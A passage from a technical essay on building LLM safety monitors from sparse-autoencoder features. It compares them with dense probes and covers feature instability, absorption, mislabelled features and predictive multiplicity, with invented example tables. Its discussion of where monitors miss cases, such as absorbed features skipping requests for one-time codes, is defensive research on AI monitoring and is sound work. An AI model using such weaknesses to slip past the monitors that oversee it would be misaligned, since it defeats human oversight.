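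Other work on the same model makes it unlikely that SAE features fail in general. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and found that SAE probes were no better than dense ones overall, though they did better on a few tasks. Goodfire's monitor for Rakuten also uses Llama-3.1-8B and has an F1 of 0.96. The remaining three rows still show losses of 0.05 to 0.24, and Rahman reports that wider dictionaries, other layers and more complex classifiers did not remove the gap.

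### The contrary result from Rakuten

The Rakuten monitor is the best evidence in favour of SAE features. The team could not train on real messages because they contained customers' personal data, so it used examples written by a language model. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than the dense probes did, and their performance dropped less between artificial and real text. They also beat dense probes that read many tokens at once, which Goodfire had tuned extensively, so their advantage is not explained by the weak baseline that casts doubt on other favourable results.

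Goodfire gives four possible reasons:

- The change from artificial to real text may be larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- The dictionary is small, with 8 features for each activation in the list instead of the more usual 32. A small dictionary is less likely to split one concept across several features.
- The monitor labels individual tokens, while most other studies classify whole texts.
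- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which the underlying model handles less well than English.

Goodfire's own data give some support to the last reason. SAE probes beat dense probes on Japanese and on mixed text but not on English alone, although the comparison used different SAEs for different languages. Independent results from Tyagi and Heimersheim also support the idea that SAE probes tolerate artificial training data. When they added 10 or 20 times as many machine-written spam emails, their SAE probes kept improving, even though the classifiers as a group got worse.

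Goodfire sells interpretability services and wrote the report with its customer, Rakuten, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. But Goodfire also reports that a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the SAE probes on one measure and better on another, which a purely promotional report might have left out. We can learn little about points tables from the result, because the best SAE probe was a random forest rather than a short sum.

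SAE features may also help when there are no harmful examples to train on. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. For one such detector, switching from activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The detector is still far less accurate than a good probe trained on labelled examples.

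Better SAEs could in principle remove the disadvantage, but progress has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement over time. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats older ones on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but is only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

### Three sources of loss

A points table can lose accuracy in three places. The SAE's features may miss information in the activations, the builder may keep too few of those features, and rounding may distort their weights. Each loss has a different remedy, so a builder who knows only the total loss won't know which remedy to use.

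Smith and colleagues measured the first loss directly by training one linear probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The probes had the same form and number of weights, so any difference had to come from the SAE. The reconstruction lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. For unfamiliar requests, the chance of ranking a harmful request below a harmless one rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the 0.048 loss to 0.039.

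Rahman attributes the loss of accuracy to how SAEs are trained. They are trained to reconstruct activations closely, so they concentrate on the directions in which activations vary most. If safe and unsafe prompts differ along a direction that accounts for only 1% of the total variation, an SAE can leave that direction out and its reconstruction error will rise by just one percentage point. A dense probe can still find the direction because it is trained only to separate the two groups.

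This loss also appears when noisy labels and ambiguous concepts can't be the cause. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Dense probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

The second loss, from keeping few features, depends heavily on the target. In the DeepMind experiments, the best single feature could not separate the training examples. Five features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with about 1,000 features, but 10 were competitive for harassment when there was plenty of training data. On toxic text, Gallifant and colleagues saw F1 fall from 0.85–0.90 with all features to 0.75–0.80 with lists of 10 to 50. In another of their comparisons, which averages over transfers between languages, the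 short lists did better, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

Rudin values sparse models because people can think about only five to nine things at once. By that standard, a probe with 16 features is already difficult to read and one with 128 is unreadable, so an auditor could not check the most accurate SAE probes by hand.

The third loss, from rounding, is the least studied, and nobody appears to have measured it alone on a monitor built from SAE features. The nearest evidence is the drop in accuracy of about 2.5 percentage points that Spanioli and David found, but it combines rounding with the change to on/off features and comes from much longer sums. On/off features can cause a loss by themselves. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using them made SAE probes worse when the probes used whole texts.

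### A ladder of models

A builder can measure all three losses by fitting a series of models to the same training data and testing them on the same test data. Each model differs from the one before it in as few ways as possible. The series starts with the dense probe, then moves to a linear probe on all SAE features, one on 128 features, one on 16, and finally a points table with the same 16 features. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the total loss is

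$$A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{points}} = (A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{all}}) + (A_{\text{all}} - A_{16}) + (A_{16} - A_{\text{points}})$$

The three brackets are the losses from the dictionary, from keeping few features, and from turning the model into points. Here are invented results for the phishing monitor:

| Model | AUROC, familiar requests | AUROC, new attack styles |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 0.985 | 0.970 |
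| All features | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| 128 features | 0.976 | 0.906 |
| 16 features | 0.952 | 0.885 |
| Points table, 16 items | 0.944 | 0.879 |

On familiar requests, the table loses 0.041 in total, and 0.028 of that comes from cutting the features down to 16, so a longer table would help. On new attack styles, the total loss is 0.091, and the dictionary causes 0.055 of it. Choosing different features from this dictionary or changing their points is unlikely to recover much of that 0.055, so the builder would have to find a better SAE or keep the dense probe. A builder who tested only on familiar requests would have worked on the table's length instead.

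For a fair comparison, the dense probe must be able to use the same tokens as the other models, unlike in the studies that gave it only the last token. The builder should tune every model on validation data and use the test data only at the end. Converting features to on/off values and rounding their weights are separate changes, so it is worth adding a model with 16 on/off features and decimal weights between the last two rows.

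The probe on all features needs special care. With 16,384 weights and a few hundred examples, it may learn accidents of the training data and do worse than the probe with 128 features. The dictionary would then look worse than it is. Training another probe on the SAE's reconstruction, as Smith and colleagues did, helps to reveal this. A linear probe with weights $v$ on the reconstruction computes

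$$v \cdot \hat{x} = (W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} v) \cdot f + v \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

The reconstruction probe is also a linear probe on the features $f$, so the features contain everything it uses. If it does better than the probe on all features, the feature probe's shortfall comes from poor fitting, not missing information. The equation holds for a single token and for averages over tokens, but not for each feature's maximum over tokens.

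Small test sets can hide the losses. Tillman and Mossing had 149 positive and 373 negative examples for harassment. With that many examples, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.018, more than twice the rounding loss in the invented table. Comparing two models on the same examples helps, because much of the random variation from easy and hard examples cancels out. The builder draws a random sample from the test examples, with repeats allowed, calculates the AUROC of both models on that sample, and records the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows how uncertain the measured difference is.

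Two extra models are useful as controls. The first uses a partly random SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either an SAE's feature directions or its activation pattern at random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A good AUROC with 16 features is therefore weak evidence that the features represent what their labels suggest.

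The other control is a sparse classifier that only counts words. Gallifant and colleagues included a word-count model in their comparison, and SAE features beat it. But if a short list of words did as well as the phishing table, the builder would have little reason to use an SAE, because checking whether a request contains the word "password" doesn't require running a language model.

### Why the clinical result may not carry over

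Rudin's claim depends on columns that already mean something. A logistic regression and a random forest for heart disease both start from the same blood pressure readings, so the simple model has the same information as the complex one. In the phishing monitor, the dense probe uses the activations directly, while the points table uses features that capture them imperfectly. Every feature is calculated from the activations, so the features can't add information, but they can make some of the existing information easier to use. A fairer medical parallel would be to compare a neural network given an X-ray with a points score based on someone's incomplete written description of it.

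Medical outcomes are also hard to predict. Whether a patient has a stroke next year depends on many things that no one has recorded, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a simple one can do almost as well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, 2023) develops this argument. The breast-lesion score's AUROC of 0.853 may be close to the best possible with the few facts on its card. For harmful requests, the evidence is usually in the text, and a dense probe can reach 0.999, so there is little unavoidable error to hide a simpler model's weaknesses.

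The contrast is not absolute, because people disagree about what counts as harassment and labels for AI safety data contain mistakes. When Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 examples from a well-known grammar dataset, the majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Where harm is a matter of judgement, dense probes may also fall well short of perfect accuracy, and a points table might then come close to their accuracy.

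It is also unclear whether a concept like "harmful intent" can be written as a short sum. Smith and colleagues had assumed that it combined a few basic ideas such as danger and violence. They now think the concept may be more complicated, their SAEs may be missing some of the ideas, or the SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as clearly as real ones. The researcher Sam Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise much better. On this view, the failure is evidence against the belief that classifiers using few concepts are more robust.

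Rudin's other argument, that readable models help people improve their data, applies better here. While building their probes, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. All the questions in the dataset were harmless, and all the harmful examples were instructions. The team fixed this before training the final probes, which also helped the dense probe. A builder can therefore use SAE features to clean the data and then deploy a dense probe. SAE features may not be necessary for this, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by looking at the text that most strongly activated a dense probe.

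Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to remove misleading ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three tasks. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels seemed, then dropped the least relevant. AUROC on altered test data rose by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not improve on the third. Both gains were small compared with the accuracy the probes had lost on the altered data.

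### Detecting with a dense probe and explaining with features

If dense probes detect better and features are easier to read, one compromise is to use both. Rahman proposes InterpGuard, in which a dense probe flags prompts. For flagged prompts only, an SAE then lists the ten most active features with their labels. The dense probe has an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets not used in its training. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten features relates to safety.

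Rudin objects to this kind of arrangement. A second model used to explain the first can't match it perfectly, because if it did, the first model would be unnecessary. Even an explanation that predicts every decision correctly may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which approximated the tool's scores with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS could have produced the same scores from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

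InterpGuard has the same weakness. The ten most active features describe the prompt, and they would be the same whatever weights the probe had. Suppose the worried bank customer from the phishing example triggers the alarm. The list might include "asks for login details" and "urgency", which would look like a convincing explanation even if the probe had reacted to the formatting of the pasted email. The 98% figure doesn't rule this out, because a harmless question about computer security could easily activate safety features too. It would be more useful to know how often such features appear when the probe raises a false alarm.

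A better explanation would start from the probe's own calculation. Suppose that the probe computes $s = w_0 + w \cdot x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If $d_j$ is the direction that the decoder adds for feature $j$, the score splits exactly into

$$s = \underbrace{w_0 + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\sum_j f_j\,(w \cdot d_j)}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{w \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

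Each feature now has a number for how much it raised or lowered this score, and the last term is the part that no feature accounts for. Suppose the customer's message gets a score of 2.0 from a probe that flags everything above 0. The constant is −3.0, the login feature adds 1.5, urgency adds 0.8 and all other features together add 0.4. These sum to −0.3, which would not trigger the alarm, so the message is flagged because of the unexplained part, which adds 2.3.

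This method partly answers Rudin's objection, since the explanation and the unexplained part together make up the probe's actual calculation. A reviewer can see when the explanation is inadequate, but this may happen often. If Rahman is right that SAEs discard the directions that best separate safe from unsafe prompts, much of a good probe's score will fall into the unexplained part. The rest may be spread over hundreds of small contributions. Labels can also be wrong, as they can in a points table.

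How much this matters depends on what happens after the monitor flags a conversation. If a person reads every flagged conversation, the features only need to help that person find the relevant passage, and a more accurate dense probe is probably the better choice. If the system automatically blocks a customer's account, the customer may want to challenge the decision. A points table can show exactly which items led to the decision, while a list of active features may include some that played no part in it.

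## Checking that the features are real, stable and correctly labelled

In a clinical risk score, "Age 75 or over" means the same thing in every hospital. An SAE feature belongs to one dictionary, and its label is a guess. An auditor who reads "asks for login details: +4" in the phishing table therefore has to check whether the feature picks out one stable thing and whether the label describes it correctly.

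### Different dictionaries from the same data

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If a model had one true list of features and SAEs found it, the seed would hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

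Even with nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had accurate labels, so an accurate label doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and only about 10% reappeared in 5% of runs or fewer. The results are probably better partly because the dictionaries were smaller (16,384 features) and because a match required only similar decoder directions.

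The unstable features were also less important. They were active less often, and 39% of their labels mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. A builder would therefore probably lose little by restricting the shortlist to stable features, although nobody appears to have tested this on a safety monitor.

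Unstable features still carry some information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs cover much the same region of activation space, but each run divides the region differently. A signal for urgency might be a single feature in one dictionary and a mixture of three in another. This doesn't affect a dense probe, which reads the activations directly, but a five-item table may have room for the signal only when it is a single feature.

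Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens. An older SAE design with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less accurately.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for its Gemma models, started from the same seed. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore agree more than two independent ones would, so builders should also be careful when they compare public dictionaries.

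### Splitting

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Larger dictionaries can also merge ideas. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one may use nine, one for each combination, because SAE training rewards having fewer features active at once. Leask and colleagues found real examples, such as a feature for Einstein that they could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no single dictionary size is right, and advise trying several to see which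 suits the task.

Splitting is a particular problem for a short table. If "asks for login details" splits into features for passwords, PINs and one-time codes, covering the original idea takes three of the five places. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) look for splits by adding features to a small classifier one at a time. They treat a rise in F1 of more than 0.03 as a sign of a split. In one dictionary, they found separate features for words starting with a capital L and with a small l. A builder can combine such a group into a single item that counts if any of its features is active, which keeps the table short but leaves more features to check.

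### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The separate feature's decoder direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction.

This happens because SAE training penalises active features. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can build the first letter into the "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature, so the penalty falls.

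Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE stopped detecting the general feature whenever the specific one was present. They then tested hundreds of SAEs from real language models and found absorption in all of them, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. A linear probe on the activations still correctly classified the words that the SAE features missed, so the information was present in the activations.

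Absorption can make a monitor miss cases. Suppose the phishing monitor's dictionary also contains a feature for one-time codes, and it has absorbed part of "asks for login details". An urgent message from a fake bank that asks for a code would then score 5 instead of 9, which lowers the stated risk from 97% to 66%. The same error could affect every request for a code, as if a blood pressure cuff gave normal readings for everyone with diabetes. Results on a test set with few of these requests would still look fine.

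Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how common such gaps are, whatever their cause. For each feature, they gave a language model texts that activated the feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features with very good label scores, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. A builder who drew five of these well-labelled features at random would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of the 82. Fitting should lower that chance, because a feature that misses many harmful training examples is less likely to enter the table.

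There is less evidence on rarer features. Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were seldom active or that needed a long passage to activate, which made up 79% of the largest dictionaries. Safety features could easily be among them. Among the features they could test, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between larger dictionaries, which gives monitor builders a second reason to start with a small one.

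### Partly random dictionaries

At the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Korznikov and colleagues presented two tests of whether SAEs find real features. One used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in ordinary text. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

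In a test with artificial features, all four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. This matters for safety because requests about phishing or weapons make up a tiny share of the text used to train a typical SAE. The artificial features were uncorrelated, unlike those in real models, so the exact percentages may not apply to real models.

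The other test used real language models and the partly random SAEs that can serve as controls when a builder measures accuracy. One version kept the feature directions at their starting values, another let them move only slightly, and a third fixed the encoder weights. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on sparse probing, on how well language models could label their features (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

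But no single baseline did all of this. In the main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, one version scored 0.73 for editing and 0.66 for probing with one feature, while another scored 0.55 for editing and 0.69 for probing. Trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons, and the gap widened when the probe used five features, as the phishing table does. With five features in the Gemma-2-2B experiment, the trained SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80.

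The results therefore show that good scores are easy to get without SAE training, though not that the training is useless. Korznikov and colleagues explain that almost any concept will match some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same when they trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Some of the features still got high label scores, but few of them reappeared when the seed changed. Testing stability can therefore expose meaningless features that get high label scores.

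### Labels that don't fit

To label a feature, a language model usually reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and its success rate is the label's score.

Labels made this way are often too broad. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature publicly labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" that detected only "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", detected the word "Hates" in film titles. An auditor is more likely to miss a wrong label if it sounds relevant to safety. A table that awarded points for "third-person singular verbs" would look odd,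 and the auditor could then find out what the feature detected.

The quality of labels also depends on which model writes them. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had three models describe features of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the features' activations. The pass mark was a correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual activations. One model's descriptions passed 43% of the time, and another's passed 80% of the time.

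A common way to check a feature's label is to turn the feature up and see how the model's output changes, but a monitor depends on when the feature is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial model with known features and found cases where an SAE feature could steer the output precisely but was never active when the matching concept was present. A monitor that relied on such a feature would miss the concept, even though the feature would pass a steering test.

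Conversely, a label may accurately describe the texts that activate a feature but poorly predict the effect of steering with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labelled as an AI disclaimer, a statement by the model that it is only an AI. When they turned the feature up, the model replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although many of the outputs were no longer fully coherent. A monitor could still use this feature, but the result would be a reason not to claim that the feature causes disclaimers.

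### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

A feature can have an accurate label and still be in the monitor for a bad reason. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues) describes an early case at Anthropic in 2024. The researchers trained classifiers on mostly machine-written examples to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. Classifiers on SAE features performed about as well as classifiers on raw activations, but the researchers asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

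Because the team could read the features, they noticed one with a large negative weight, which counted as a sign of harmlessness. It was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings. In three of the artificial datasets, it was active in 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. Formatting has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous, so the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in how the examples were written.

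The team then removed the feature and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on several of the artificial test sets, but this does not prove that the feature was useful, because those test sets probably contained the same accidental pattern as the training data. Removing the feature made no difference on prompts written by people.

The "security-training context" feature in the phishing table, worth −3 points, is suspect for the same reason. If most of the harmless examples came from a company's staff training material, the feature may have got its points because it detects where the examples came from.

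Such accidents may be common. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined a sparse classifier that predicts when a language model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They checked whether each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt's format, the order of the answers, or the text's topic and length. By their criterion, 95.5% of the features the classifier used were contaminated.

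That number is less alarming than it looks because each check ranked a feature against the others, and a feature passed only if it stayed out of the top fifth on all four. If the four rankings were independent and random, $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of features would still fail. The checks are useful for finding suspicious features, but an auditor should compare the failure rate with that of randomly chosen features before drawing conclusions from it.

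### A test for each item

A table with five items is short enough to test each one thoroughly. Before seeing any test data, the builder should write down what each item means, including how to treat borderline cases. For the login feature, the definition might read, "The text asks someone to reveal a password, PIN or one-time code. Merely mentioning a password does not count." Without a fixed definition, the builder may be tempted to adjust the label to fit whatever the feature happened to do. Two people should then mark the test texts using this definition, without seeing the feature's activations.

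Next, the builder measures how often the feature is active when the concept is present and when it is absent. The texts without the concept need to be chosen most carefully. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested features that were supposed to detect when a particular name had a certain grammatical role in a sentence. The test used 50 prompts where the name had that role and 200 where the name didn't appear, so a feature that detected the name in any role would have done equally well.

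Weng and colleagues use a stricter method, in which a language model rewrites a text to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. A feature that depends on the topic or the style will be active on both versions. For the login feature, the original text might ask for a password and the rewrite might say that the bank will never ask for one.

Here are some invented results for the login feature:

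| Test texts | Number | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a password or PIN | 180 | 173 (96%) |
| Ask for a one-time code | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mention passwords without asking for one | 100 | 22 (22%) |
| Have nothing to do with logins | 200 | 0 (0%) |

The feature is active on 181 of the 200 texts that ask for login details, or about 90%, but this combined figure hides that it misses most requests for one-time codes, which could be absorption. Twenty texts are too few to be sure, so the builder should write more of these requests. If the gap is real, the builder can look for another feature that is active on the missed texts and count the item as present if either is active. The third row suggests that the feature responds partly to the mere mention of passwords, so worried customers will sometimes get 4 points by mistake. The feature is active on none of the 200 texts in the last row,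 but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The builder then removes the feature and fits the table again, because deleting an item without changing the other points shows only how much the current table depends on it. If accuracy hardly changes, other features carry the same information, which is one reason why many different monitors can fit the same data equally well. If accuracy falls everywhere, the feature is probably useful. If it falls only on test data from the same source as the training data, the feature may be detecting an accident of how that data was collected, as in the bioweapons classifier. The builder therefore needs at least one test set that other people collected in a different way.

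Finally, the builder repeats the work with a second dictionary trained from a different random seed. This is practical for small models. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train each SAE. For a large model, it may take too much compute.

To find a feature in the new dictionary, the builder should compare activations on the same test texts, because a similar direction isn't enough. Bal found that in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that matched a true feature's direction were never active when the true feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained SAE. The builder should then fit a whole new table and check whether it flags the same requests.

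### Comparison with clinical raters

Clinicians have a similar problem with score items that depend on judgement. Two radiologists looking at the same scan can disagree about whether a lesion has a spiculated margin, which adds 2 points to the breast-lesion score. To test such an item, researchers have two or more clinicians assess the same patients separately and calculate how often they agree.

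The raw percentage can mislead because people also agree by chance, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each radiologist calls 20% of margins spiculated and they agree on 88% of scans. By chance, they would agree on a share of $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $0.20/0.32$, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

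A single SAE feature doesn't have this problem, since the same model and dictionary should always give the same result for the same text. The closest equivalent of a second radiologist is a second dictionary. The builder can record whether the matching features from the two dictionaries are active on each of a few hundred texts, then calculate kappa. Kappa is especially important for rare features. If two features are each active on 1% of texts, they can agree on 98% of texts without ever being active on the same one, which would give a kappa slightly below zero.

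Human raters still need to decide whether the concept is present. If two people can't agree on what counts as "impersonates an institution", nobody can measure how accurate the feature is. The study by Tian and colleagues comes close to a clinical rater study. Its raters judged whether 102 texts resembled a feature's usual examples, without knowing which texts had activated it. Among them were texts that had activated the feature and texts for unrelated features, included to check that the raters were paying attention. The raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, against 83% of those that had activated it. The feature had therefore missed texts it should have activated on, although at least one of the raters was also an author of the study.

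A hospital can reduce disagreement between radiologists by writing a clearer definition and training them to use it, but rewriting a feature's label doesn't change when the feature is active. A builder therefore has to change the label to fit the feature, choose another feature or train a new dictionary. Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't rule out absorption, which comes from the way SAEs are trained, whatever the seed. Two dictionaries can agree perfectly and both miss every request for a one-time code.

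## Counting the monitors that fit equally well

Even if every item in the phishing table passes its tests, many other tables would fit the data about as well. Suppose a colleague repeats the work with a different sample of requests and gets a table with two different features and the same AUROC. The two tables agree on most requests, but when they disagree, whether a request gets through depends on which table the company happened to install. Statisticians have developed ways to count such cases, mainly for medicine and criminal justice, and monitor builders can use them with few changes.

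### Rashomon sets, ambiguity and discrepancy

Rashomon sets are named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman brought the idea into machine learning in 2001 to warn that if several models fit the data equally well and each leads to a different explanation, nobody should trust the explanation from just one of them.

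Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned the warning into something people can measure. They start with a chosen classifier $f_0$, a class $\mathcal{F}$ of allowed classifiers and a margin $\epsilon$. If $e(f)$ is the share of training examples that $f$ gets wrong, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; e(f) - e(f_0) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

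For the phishing monitor, $\mathcal{F}$ could be all points tables with at most five items, and $\epsilon$ could be one percentage point. Marx and colleagues then define two measures over $n$ cases. Let $D(f)$ be the set of cases on which $f$ and $f_0$ give different answers. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the chosen one:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{f \in \mathcal{R}} D(f)\big|}{n}$$

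Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with the chosen one:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{|D(f)|}{n}$$

Ambiguity counts the cases where at least one rival monitor gives a different verdict, while discrepancy counts the most verdicts that any single rival changes. Ambiguity is therefore always at least as large. It matters to a user who wants to know whether an equally good monitor would have allowed their request. Discrepancy matters to a company that is about to replace its monitor and wants to know how many verdicts could change.

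Marx and colleagues use a small example to show how far apart ambiguity and discrepancy can be. It has 100 cases, 25 for each combination of two on/off features, and a case is positive if exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right, but four different classifiers each get three right, for 75% accuracy. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. On each combination, one classifier disagrees with the other three, so ambiguity is 100%.

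Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two classifiers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than their errors added together. This gives

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2\,e(f_0) + \epsilon$$

If a monitor gets 3% of cases wrong and its rivals may have an error rate up to one percentage point higher, the discrepancy can be at most 7%. Ambiguity has no such limit, because a large enough set of rivals could spread their errors over every case.

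Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17% in rearrest data from the COMPAS dispute, using a margin of one point. In a related dataset on violent crime, models that performed almost equally well gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

To calculate ambiguity exactly, they searched, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. If its error was within the margin, the person counted as ambiguous. Their datasets had about 20 features, and they allowed up to six hours per dataset. The same search over 16,384 SAE features is probably infeasible, so a monitor builder has to sample rival monitors instead.

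### Conflicting probabilities

Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer and very different risks. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show an artificial example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions, but one gives a certain case a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%. They therefore record, for each case, the lowest and highest probability that any near-equal model assigns:

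$$V_\epsilon(x_i) = \Big[\min_{g} g(x_i),\; \max_{g} g(x_i)\Big]$$

A patient's viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any equally good model gives them. Ambiguity and discrepancy then count a conflict whenever a rival model's probability differs from the chosen model's by at least a set amount, such as 20 percentage points. With that threshold, ambiguity was 35.3% and discrepancy 3.6% on a breast cancer dataset, while on a sleep apnoea dataset they were 95.8% and 1.2%. For nearly every apnoea patient, at least one equally good model gave a risk that differed by 20 points or more, but switching to any single rival would have changed the risk that much for at most about one patient in 80.

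Two equally good breast-lesion scores from Liu and colleagues can give the same patient different risks. A 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other listed signs gets −2 points on the original card, so the estimated risk is 22.8%. The alternative card ignores the oval shape and gives 1 point for age, so the estimate is 34.6%.

The cards are short enough to compare on every kind of patient. A lesion can be oval, irregular or neither, its margin can be circumscribed, spiculated or neither, and the patient can be under 45, between 45 and 59, or 60 and over. That makes 27 kinds of patient. The two cards differ by 10 points or more on four of these kinds, all with oval lesions that lack a circumscribed margin.

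| Patient with an oval lesion | Original card | Alternative card |
|---|---|---|
| Age 45–59, no listed margin | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| Age 45–59, spiculated margin | 35.2% | 50.0% |
| Age 60 or over, no listed margin | 42.4% | 57.9% |
| Age 60 or over, spiculated margin | 57.6% | 72.2% |

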